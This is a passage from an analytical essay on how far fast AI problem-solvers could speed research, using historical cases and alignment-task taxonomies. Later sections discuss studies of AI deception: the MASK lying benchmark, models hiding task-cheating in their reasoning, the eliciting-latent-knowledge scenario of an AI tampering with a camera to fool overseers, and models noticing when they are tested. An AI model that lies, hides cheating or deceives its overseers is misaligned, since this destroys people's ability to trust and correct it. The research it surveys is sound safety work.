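This reduces the possible gain from handing over only the solving. Suppose that, in the previous section's ten-week project, two of the six weeks of solving were spent noticing that the question needed to change and changing it. The solver could then speed up only the other four weeks. The share p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the greatest possible speed-up falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. A solver could avoid this by making the changes itself, but its weak judgment would then affect the result, as in the loose version. If it instead went back to a person for each change, that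 person would have to keep up with the details of work they had not done.

Simon also warned that someone who solves a large problem piece by piece can easily neglect how the pieces affect each other, and that a later decision may undo the reasons for an earlier one. An AI working on sycophancy might make a model less likely to abandon right answers, then make its tone friendlier without checking whether that brought the old problem back. A separate scoring rule for each piece would not catch the effect of one piece on another.

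Simon's argument applies most strongly to work where the goal itself is unclear, and there a person will probably find it hardest to hand over the problem and wait for a solution. It applies less to problems that keep their structure from start to finish. Someone who asks for a proof of an exact statement, for example, can wait for the proof, however many times the solver reformulates the problem along the way.

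Simon also thought that structuring a problem takes no special ability. He expected that a system that searches for solutions, and can draw on a large memory for new requirements and alternatives, could both structure problems and solve them. Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, and Sawyer quotes him as saying that formulating problems seems to be "a faculty of a different order". If Simon was right, a strong solver with broad knowledge should become good at posing problems without much extra help, but if Csikszentmihalyi was, it could stay bad at this indefinitely. The pupils' results do not settle the dispute. Good solvers posed better problems on average, as Simon would expect, but most pupils who could extend a pattern did not think to ask about it.

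### How scientists choose their topics

Professional scientists consider more than importance when they choose problems. Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), analysed millions of abstracts of biomedical papers. They built a network of chemicals linked by papers, and classified each link by whether it was new and whether it joined separate areas of knowledge or filled in a familiar one. Risky choices were rare, and the mix of strategies stayed very stable over the years. Papers from risky research were more likely to have a large impact, but not by enough to make up for the danger of having nothing to publish.

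Rzhetsky and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), asked how well such choices serve science as a whole. They inferred from 30 years of papers and patents that scientists typically stay close to molecules that are already important. This strategy works well when a field is young, and it supports careers that need steady output. They then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and found that scientists in a mature field would make discoveries much faster if they took more risks and published their failures.

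These findings weaken the assumption that an AI must match the problem choices people make. A scientist who is very good at judging which problems are worth solving may still pick a safe topic because a grant or a job depends on it. A fast solver would reduce the time lost to a failed project, so it might encourage scientists to take more of the risks that the simulations favour, even if it couldn't judge problems itself.

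However, both studies cover only problem selection. The questions in the network all have the same form, whether one substance is related to another, so nobody has to pose them. The simulations also reward the number of links found, regardless of their importance. That may be a fair simplification for chemistry, but probably not for alignment.

### A taste test for alignment applicants

Alignment researchers have begun to test the research taste of people who want to enter the field. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 applicants to the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, which places about 120 people with AI safety mentors. The applicants read a fictional scenario about nanobots and evaluated a proposed research direction. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted to work with.

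The test modestly predicted the rankings. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills did about as well, at 62%. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier.

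The correlation between the taste score and the composite score was only 0.03. This is weaker evidence that taste and technical skill are separate than it first appears, because MATS had already used the composite score to decide who reached this stage, and such selection can hide a correlation that exists among all applicants. The test was also optional for each mentor's programme, and those who took it had higher composite scores on average than those who did not. If the two scores are independent, adding them should raise the 63% to roughly 68%, which is still far from reliable.

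Mentors may also prefer an applicant for many reasons other than good taste, so being ranked by a mentor doesn't show that an applicant has it. MATS's account suggests that mentors could also see the test scores, so some may have used them when ranking.

The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Perhaps current AI can evaluate a research direction about as well as a strong applicant, or a well-written answer may earn a high score without much judgment behind it. It is hard to tell which from a written test, because nobody carries out the research to find out who was right.

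### From pupils and artists to AI

The studies of pupils and artists probably overstate how closely the ability to solve problems is linked to the ability to choose them among researchers. In a school class, some pupils understand the subject and others don't, which alone makes the same pupils better at both tasks. Professional researchers have all passed many tests of solving ability, so differences in their taste may have much more to do with experience, mentors and luck. The tasks are also very different. A pupil has a few minutes to ask something about a pattern of dots, and a teacher can see at once whether the question makes sense, but the value of a research question can stay unclear for years.

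The correlations are also hard to apply to AI, because they come from people who learned to pose and solve problems at the same schools and from the same books. Developers can train an AI on millions of problems with checkable answers and give it hardly any practice at deciding what to ask. We can't tell from a correlation among people what happens when someone improves one skill so much more than the other.

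Cai's comparison of the two countries may be a better guide, because the two groups differed greatly in routine skill but hardly at all in asking ambitious questions or interpreting an answer. But the countries' schools differ in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

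## What do historical cases show about well-chosen problems?

Cai's pupils had minutes to think of a question, but researchers can take decades. For a few famous problems, we can roughly date when people stated the problem precisely and when they solved it. From this we can estimate how long it took to pose the problem, how long it took to solve it, and how much time a very fast solver would have saved. These estimates are in calendar time, so they include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

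### A question that lacked a definition

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". They asked for a procedure that could take any statement in first-order logic and determine in finitely many steps whether it is universally valid. First-order logic is a formal language that can express much of mathematics.

Only half of the decision problem was well posed in 1928, although all of it appeared to be. The problem asked for a procedure that determines whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. If such a procedure exists, someone can write it down and others can check that it works, as logicians had already done for several restricted classes of statements. But proving that no procedure exists requires a claim about every possible procedure, and nobody had yet defined "procedure" exactly.

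Alan Turing heard about the problem in lectures at Cambridge in 1935 and published a definition of a procedure in "On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem" (1936). He considered what a person does when calculating on paper: read a symbol, write a symbol, move to a neighbouring square, and switch between a limited number of states of mind. He defined a procedure as anything a simple machine can do with these steps.

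The answer followed fairly quickly. Turing showed that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0, because such a machine could be used to build another that does the opposite of what the first predicts. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical statement that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A procedure that decides whether any given statement is provable would therefore also decide the printing question, so no such procedure exists.

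Alonzo Church had reached the same answer slightly earlier with a different definition. Kurt Gödel found Church's definition unconvincing but accepted Turing's. No calculation could have shown that either definition was right, since that depends on whether it matches what people mean by a procedure.

A fast solver given the 1928 question would have searched for something that does not exist. Its failures might have led people to suspect sooner that the answer was no, but they would still have needed the definition. Once they had the definition, a solver would have saved them months at most. If solving took no more than one of the eight years, instant solving would have made the whole project at most 1.14 times as fast.

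### Public-key cryptography, posed twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way to avoid this in "New Directions in Cryptography" (1976). Each user would have one procedure for locking messages and another for unlocking them. The pair had to be easy to generate and quick to use, and unlocking had to reverse locking. It also had to be infeasible to work out the unlocking procedure from the locking one, so that users could publish their locking procedures.

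Diffie had been thinking about such questions for several years. The paper included a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line, but no practical example of the full system. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one about five months later. Rivest and Shamir proposed dozens of schemes, and Adleman kept breaking them, until they arrived at RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

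James Ellis had already posed much the same problem in 1970 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept the work secret until 1997. Nobody there found a practical solution for almost four years. Then Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and worked out essentially the RSA scheme in an evening.

A fast solver would therefore have saved about five months at MIT but almost four years at GCHQ, where most of the delay was spent waiting for someone who knew the right number theory to hear the question. The share of working hours spent on solving leaves out this waiting time. An AI with expert knowledge of every field could remove many such waits, even in projects where solving takes little time.

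The problem was well posed, but a computer could not have graded the answers. A computer can easily test whether decrypting a message recovers the original, but no test shows that a code is infeasible to break. Hellman and Ralph Merkle published another public-key system in 1978, and it looked secure until Shamir broke it in 1982. A fast solver would have needed an equally good attacker to check its proposals.

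### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues found that an unfolded enzyme can return to its working shape by itself, which suggested that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. Researchers then tried to predict the shape from the sequence. The question was clear, but it was hard to tell which methods worked, because researchers could tune them on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

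In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a blind test of protein shape prediction held every two years. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have not yet published, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain is close to its correct position.

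The best team's median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on those proteins and about 92 across all proteins, roughly as accurate as an experiment. Solving the problem took 26 years from the first CASP and about 60 years from Anfinsen's experiments.

A very fast solver in 1994 would have saved a lot of that time, plausibly a decade or more, but probably not all of it. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures, whereas the public database held only a few thousand in 1994. Ahdritz and colleagues later retrained an open copy, OpenFold, and got nearly the same accuracy from about 10,000 protein chains. The database reached that size around 1999. But the method also uses a great deal of computing and large collections of protein sequences, most of which biologists gathered later.

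CASP also left out how the protein chain folds, which biologists wanted to know. It tests only the final shape. AlphaFold 2 does not explain the folding process either. The problem was still a good choice because the shape is useful in itself, for example to people who design drugs.

### Thousands of papers on tiny pixel changes

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy soon turned this into a precise problem. An attacker receives an image x and may add any change δ whose size, by some fixed measure, is at most ε:

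‖δ‖ ≤ ε

One common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The defender's score is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change the attacker can find.

Such clear rules made the next paper easy to write. Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It covers more than the pixel problem, so it only roughly indicates how much work went into that problem.

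Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences had little to do with the security problems that supposedly motivated them. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Researchers often imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars would crash. It is much easier to knock the sign over, and such cars need to cope with missing signs anyway.

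The team also took the best defence for images of handwritten digits and let the attacker change the background freely while keeping the digit readable. The defence failed completely. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Some defences made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered images until one is misclassified.

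Goodfellow, who wrote the critique with four others, had helped create the problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it was intended in the original paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other attacks. Instead, the best solutions improved the score more or less directly and did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow added a note that small changes could still be worth studying as basic research.

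Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend work on resistance to small pixel changes. They describe this resistance as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and note that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on narrow, formal problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones. They think research on language models has moved too far toward vague problems, since nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer and it is hard to tell whether a defence works.

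Precise rules also made mistakes easier to find. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks got past more than 50 defences from leading conferences. With a vaguer goal, the defenders could have disputed many of those failures. This is a good reason to want precise problems, but it doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' complaint, because progress on a necessary condition is of little use if the methods don't help with anything else.

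If a near-perfect defence against tiny pixel changes is possible, a very fast solver might have found it years ago and saved researchers a lot of work. The defence would not have made real classifiers secure. The main benefit might have been that researchers tested it against other attacks and noticed this sooner. But they did not need a fast solver for that, because the background test was simple. Gilmer and colleagues published it almost five years after the first report of the phenomenon.

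### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some precise problems are valuable because many other questions depend on them. One concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether a certain kind of logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be true. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

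In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows roughly like n·log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text) and no human input. Generating that many tokens in a single stream at 100 per second would take about 39 hours. This excludes the model's training and any unsuccessful attempts, but it is far shorter than the 27 years the question had been open.

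The answer mattered because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, such as finding k points in a network that are all connected to each other. If the hypothesis held, no method could be much faster than checking every group of k points. That argument no longer works, although Fortnow points out that its conclusion may still be true.

Two similar assumptions had turned out to be false earlier the same month. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. An Anthropic model lowered the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that 15 to 20 other problems are linked to this one, so that either all of them have faster methods or none do.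 People had proved these links over many years, and the links still hold, so the one result showed that all the linked problems have faster methods.

An answer in 1999 would have spared researchers 27 years of relying on a false assumption, though they might not have proved as many useful links between problems without it. They now have to choose new assumptions. Gasarch suggests that the three-number problem might need about n^1.5 steps, but allows that AI may find a slightly faster algorithm. Stating a replacement is easy, but finding one that is both likely to be true and useful to build on is much harder.

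### When solving is only a proxy

Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's most famous open questions.

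The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that people understood more, because they could do it only by finding new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI companies produce proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution no longer shows this. They worry that this could even destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

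This affects which problems are worth choosing. Biologists wanted protein shapes, and a correct shape is just as useful even if nobody understands how the AI found it. But if people value a problem mainly for the ideas that solving it produces, a proof nobody understands is worth much less. Alignment has both kinds of problems. A method that reliably stops a chatbot from flattering people is useful even if nobody knows why it works, but a team that wants to know when to trust a model needs an explanation.

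In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already rely on computer-assisted proofs and on arguments too long for any one person to absorb. A community can work through an AI's proof in the same way.

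The case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives this reply some support. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reports that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. But this was a famous result that many experts were ready to study, and a less prominent one might get no such attention.

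Another worry, which Willison quotes from Terence Tao, is that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions. If so, fast solvers would make good problems scarcer while also making them more valuable. Alignment has fewer precise problems to use up, though there are some well-known attempts to formulate them, such as eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get a model to report what it knows.

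### Comparing the cases

| Problem | Time to pose | Time to solve | What a very fast solver would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entscheidungsproblem | About eight years, 1928 to 1936 | Months | Months |
| Public-key cryptography | Several years up to 1976; by 1970 at GCHQ | Five months at MIT; one evening at GCHQ, after almost four years of waiting | Five months at MIT; almost four years at GCHQ |
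| Protein structure prediction | Question clear by the 1960s; fair test from 1994 | 26 years from the first test | Perhaps a decade or more, limited by data |
| Robustness to tiny pixel changes | About a year | Over a decade, and still largely unsolved | Much research effort, with little gain in security |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unclear; published in 1999 | 27 years until AI solved it | Up to 27 years of relying on a false assumption |

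The time saved ranges from months to decades, so no single estimate of the speed-up would fit every case. Problems that take longer to pose are not always better. Turing's definition justified the time it took, but the pixel problem took about a year to state and occupied a field for more than ten years.

A solver would help most where people have already posed many good questions and failed to answer them. In a young field with few such questions, it might answer them quickly and then have to wait for people to pose more.

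### Hamming's advice

The mathematician Richard Hamming gave some of the best-known advice on choosing problems in "You and Your Research", a 1986 talk. He described joining a table of chemists at lunch at Bell Labs and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and then why they were working on anything else. The chemists soon stopped welcoming him. One of them, Dave McCall, later told Hamming that he had thought about the question all summer, and McCall went on to have a distinguished career. Hamming had not heard of the others having similar success.

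Hamming knew many leading scientists personally, so his testimony is some evidence of how they worked. It is much weaker evidence that asking about importance made them successful. McCall may have taken the question seriously because he was already an unusually thoughtful chemist, and Hamming had no comparison group of equally able people who never heard it.

Hamming also thought that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel would have enormous consequences, but he did not count it as important because nobody knew where to start. By this definition, importance depends partly on the available solvers. A fast solver would make many more problems worth attempting, so good taste would include knowing what the solver can do. Researchers who learned what was feasible before AI might pass over good problems out of habit.

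### The problems nobody remembers

People remember problems that proved fruitful and forget most of the others, so we can learn little from famous cases about how often promising problems prove fruitful. Suppose scientists choose 1,000 problems carefully and 1,000 carelessly, and that 3% of the careful choices and 1% of the careless ones prove fruitful. A historian who studies only the 40 successes will find that 30 of them were chosen carefully, and could conclude that careful choices usually succeed, although 97% of them failed.

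The historian could not even be sure that choosing problems carefully helps. If scientists had chosen 3,000 problems carefully and 1,000 carelessly, and 1% of each group had succeeded, there would also be 30 careful successes and 10 careless ones. To tell these cases apart, the historian would need to know how many problems of each kind scientists started with, and almost nobody records this.

Hindsight also affects how we interpret the dates. We now know which definition was missing from the Entscheidungsproblem, so it seems to have taken eight years to pose properly. In 1930 the work would have looked like slow progress on a well-posed problem. A researcher who is stuck today often can't tell whether to try harder or change the question, and a solver that only tries harder could make it more tempting to keep working on a question that should be changed.

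Judgments that people made before they knew the outcome are better evidence about taste. Merkle proposed a form of public-key cryptography for a university course in 1974, but the instructor was not interested, and a journal reviewer later dismissed the idea as outside the mainstream of cryptography. Gasarch published a two-year-old draft that endorsed all three of the computing assumptions that fell in October 2026. The draft relied mainly on many people's failed attempts to find faster methods and on Gasarch's own opinion. However, the doubts that Gilmer and colleagues had about the pixel problem have largely held up.

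Even these examples are not a fair sample. People rarely tell stories about the many ideas that reviewers rightly rejected, and Gasarch posted the draft because later events had made it out of date. A fair test would need a list of problems that experts had rated before anyone worked on them, including those that led nowhere.

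## Which parts of alignment research can be posed as checkable problems?

Alignment research has few of the precise, open questions that a fast solver needs. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls it a central challenge to find concrete technical work that people can do today, because the most serious risks will arise in a future that AI has already transformed. Several researchers have sorted alignment work by how well AI could do it, and they divide it differently.

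### Africa's four categories

Africa thinks five properties determine how soon AI can automate a task: how easy the output is to check, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to be correlated, so tasks fall into four categories.

| Category | Examples from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
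|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model; proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Working out what a circuit inside a model does; designing a test for sycophancy | AI handles week-long experimental tasks by about mid-2027 |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it; deciding what a model's "persona" is in mathematical terms | Roughly a twofold gain, with no big jump within 18 months |
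| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing, or how far the evidence shows that a model is trustworthy | Probably the last that AI will automate |

Africa calls problem posing "formalization" and thinks most of the team's research agendas are stuck at that stage. In three of the five, the researchers say explicitly that they have not found the right crisp questions. The essay cites internal evidence from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and reads like advice to a team there. Africa's MATS profile, *David Demitri Africa*, now lists Africa as a research scientist at Resolution, working on the character and motivations of AI systems. Five agendas from one team are weak evidence about the whole field.

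The twofold gain is also a guess. An AI can suggest twenty ways to formalize a concern, but a person still has to judge which one captures it. Africa expects "something like 2x" from this kind of back-and-forth and calls the quantitative evidence thin. Even if the guess is right, the gain applies to only part of the four weeks that the ten-week project spends on work other than solving.

The 18 months run until September 2027, but later results are already relevant to parts of the forecast. Africa tentatively expected well-scoped mathematics to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning. Seven months later, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the lag may be very small. Open-ended technical work also seems to be ahead of the forecast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported in August on AI agents that worked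 on ten such failures, though all ten had benchmarks or automated tests to measure progress. Execution may be slower than Africa expected, since OpenAI's agents often still needed human help with longer tasks, but Africa's forecast covers only fully specified tasks.

None of this tests the prediction about formalization, because people had already stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis and chose the ten failures and how to measure them.

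### Who designs the metric?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts the field by purpose. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments for a given notion of what people want from an AI. Conceptual research involves improving that notion, including how to measure it. Direct work involves making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

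Cotton-Barratt counts designing metrics as conceptual work, even though it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part. An agent that has a metric can check whether a training method improved it, but has no comparable way to check whether the metric measures the problem that researchers are worried about. AI could therefore automate the rest of empirical research while people still design the metrics, which would make good metrics more valuable.

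Africa and Cotton-Barratt disagree about a common task, designing a sycophancy test, which Africa classifies as open-ended technical work. The three sycophancy benchmarks from the first section support Cotton-Barratt. Building each one was ordinary technical work, but they gave opposite results for the same model, and no further experiment could settle which result matters.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith asks how people can tell good research from bad. For "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. One example is the 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its cheating without removing it.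 People have a fairly good record of judging such work, because further experiments expose wrong ideas. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly.

Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, has no such test when someone needs to judge it. People can only think and argue about it, as they do in philosophy, where disagreements last for centuries. An idea's depth doesn't matter here. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Topics can also become testable over time. Researchers discussed deceptive AI long before models were capable enough for experiments on it.

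The three sets of definitions would probably sort some typical tasks as follows.

| Task | Africa | Cotton-Barratt | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a model's score on a given sycophancy benchmark | Open-ended technical work | Empirical | Number-go-up |
| Find out which stage of training causes sycophancy | Open-ended technical work | Empirical | Normal science |
| Design a new sycophancy benchmark | Open-ended technical work | Conceptual | Conceptual, unless experiments can show that it is a good one |
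| Define deception so that someone can test for it | Formalization | Conceptual | Conceptual |
| Judge whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe | Strategic judgment | Conceptual | Largely conceptual |

### From "the model deceives us" to a score

Many alignment researchers worry that an AI will deceive its developers in pursuit of goals they never intended. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns a version of this worry into a test that can score any language model. Designing the test required several decisions, each of which left out part of the original worry.

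The MASK benchmark's developers first narrowed deception to lying. A model lies if it states something it does not believe and means the listener to accept it as true. This definition leaves out misleading people with true statements, by keeping quiet, or through actions such as deliberately doing badly on a test. In a shorter announcement, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the developers acknowledge that they record lies of omission as evasion, although these still manipulate what the user believes.

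To find out what a model believes, they next ask it about a fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. Matching answers count as the model's belief. If the answers differ, they treat the model as having no belief about the fact and therefore unable to lie about it. The test could miss the most consistent liars, because a model that told the same lie in response to these neutral questions would appear honest but mistaken.

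The team then wrote about 1,500 situations that give the model a reason to say something false. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these include requests to make up statistics and half-finished drafts that contain falsehoods. Every situation concerns a fact that people can verify, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, so the set leaves out questions that only the AI can answer, where a lie would be hardest to catch. The set also leaves out unprompted lies. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, 2026) tested 16 leading models on harmless prompts and found that most showed more signs of deception as tasks got harder.

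Intent is part of the definition of lying, but the benchmark does not check for it. Ren and colleagues tried to write situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that this is enough. In one situation, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked newer and larger models about the benchmark's situations, the models called most of them implausible, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

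Ren and colleagues have some evidence for their view. They asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure to lie, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o meant to deceive anyone, since an actor can also admit that a line was false without having meant to fool the audience.

Finally, a language model classifies each answer by which version of the fact it supports, and a program compares this with the recorded belief. The honesty score is the share of situations in which the model does not lie, so a model that evades every question gets a perfect score. On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdict matched people's labels 86.4% of the time. Some of the disagreements are about what counts as lying. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an AI judge called Jev, describes a model that continued a user's draft claiming that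 George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. Jev classified this as a lie, while the benchmark's own judge labeled the model as not having committed to the claim.

Despite these omissions, the score was useful. Earlier tests of honesty had mostly measured whether a model knew the right answer. Ren and colleagues measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that models trained with more computing were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The score also gave people something to improve. Simply telling the small model Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its score by about 12 percentage points.

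Better scores on one set of lies may not carry over to others. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples, some based on MASK, and trained models to detect lies. They measured how often a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where guessing gives 50%. Training raised this from 60% to 95% for the kinds of lie it covered, but the detectors reached only 70% to 75% on other kinds. They had probably learned what each set of examples looked like. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when a stronger AI reviewed them with all the facts.

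### Eliciting latent knowledge: a careful question with no score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the case that MASK leaves out, in which the AI knows something that people cannot check. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. An AI that correctly predicts the misleading video must in some sense know about the tampering, so the problem is to train it to tell people.

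An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about what is going on, on simple cases where people are sure of the truth. But training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator puts what the model knows into words that people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

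Both give the same answers in every training case, so they get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people need the honest answer.

Christiano and colleagues test proposed solutions in a game. A builder suggests a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would fail. They want a method for which nobody can think of a counterexample despite trying hard. An AI could play both roles, but someone would still have to decide whether a counterexample is plausible, and a method might survive only because nobody thought of the counterexample that breaks it.

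Researchers could stage some tampering and give the reporter a numerical score for its answers. But people can grade only cases where they know the truth, and a reporter could pass by predicting what the graders know. A high score would not show that it answers honestly in cases they can't grade.

In 2021 the team hoped to make significant progress within a year on solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. Over four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, wrote that the field still lacked a precise formal framework for the problem. They supplied one, using diagrams of what affects what in the AI's environment, what the AI observes, and what its training can reward. They proved that no training method based only on feedback about the AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct. Much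 as in the vault example, an AI that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training.

Other people can check this proof, so part of the problem is now well posed. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internals, or methods that usually work but offer no guarantee. People still have to judge whether the formal definition of honesty captures what they care about, as they did with Turing's definition of a procedure.

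### What happens if AI takes over the judgment too?

Before releasing a model, a company has to judge whether it is safe by combining test scores, theorems and other evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at AISI, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could get this judgment disastrously wrong even if it is not trying to sabotage anything.

A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot define one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. An AI that learns such a task from human approval will learn people's mistakes too.

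One such task is deciding how much people can infer about a much more capable model from a measure like the MASK score. Another is combining pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Even if every paper they rely on is sound, people could become far too confident by treating the papers as independent. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly working against them, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one would, it falls only to 33%.

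Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make ones that are harder to find. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the errors they notice. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

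In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But in alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

This is an argument about what could happen, and it includes no measured rate of undetected errors in human or AI research. In the strict version of the solver without taste, people would also do the fuzzy tasks themselves. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that seemingly precise tasks contain many small judgments. For instance, an AI told to search for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

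### How large is the checkable part?

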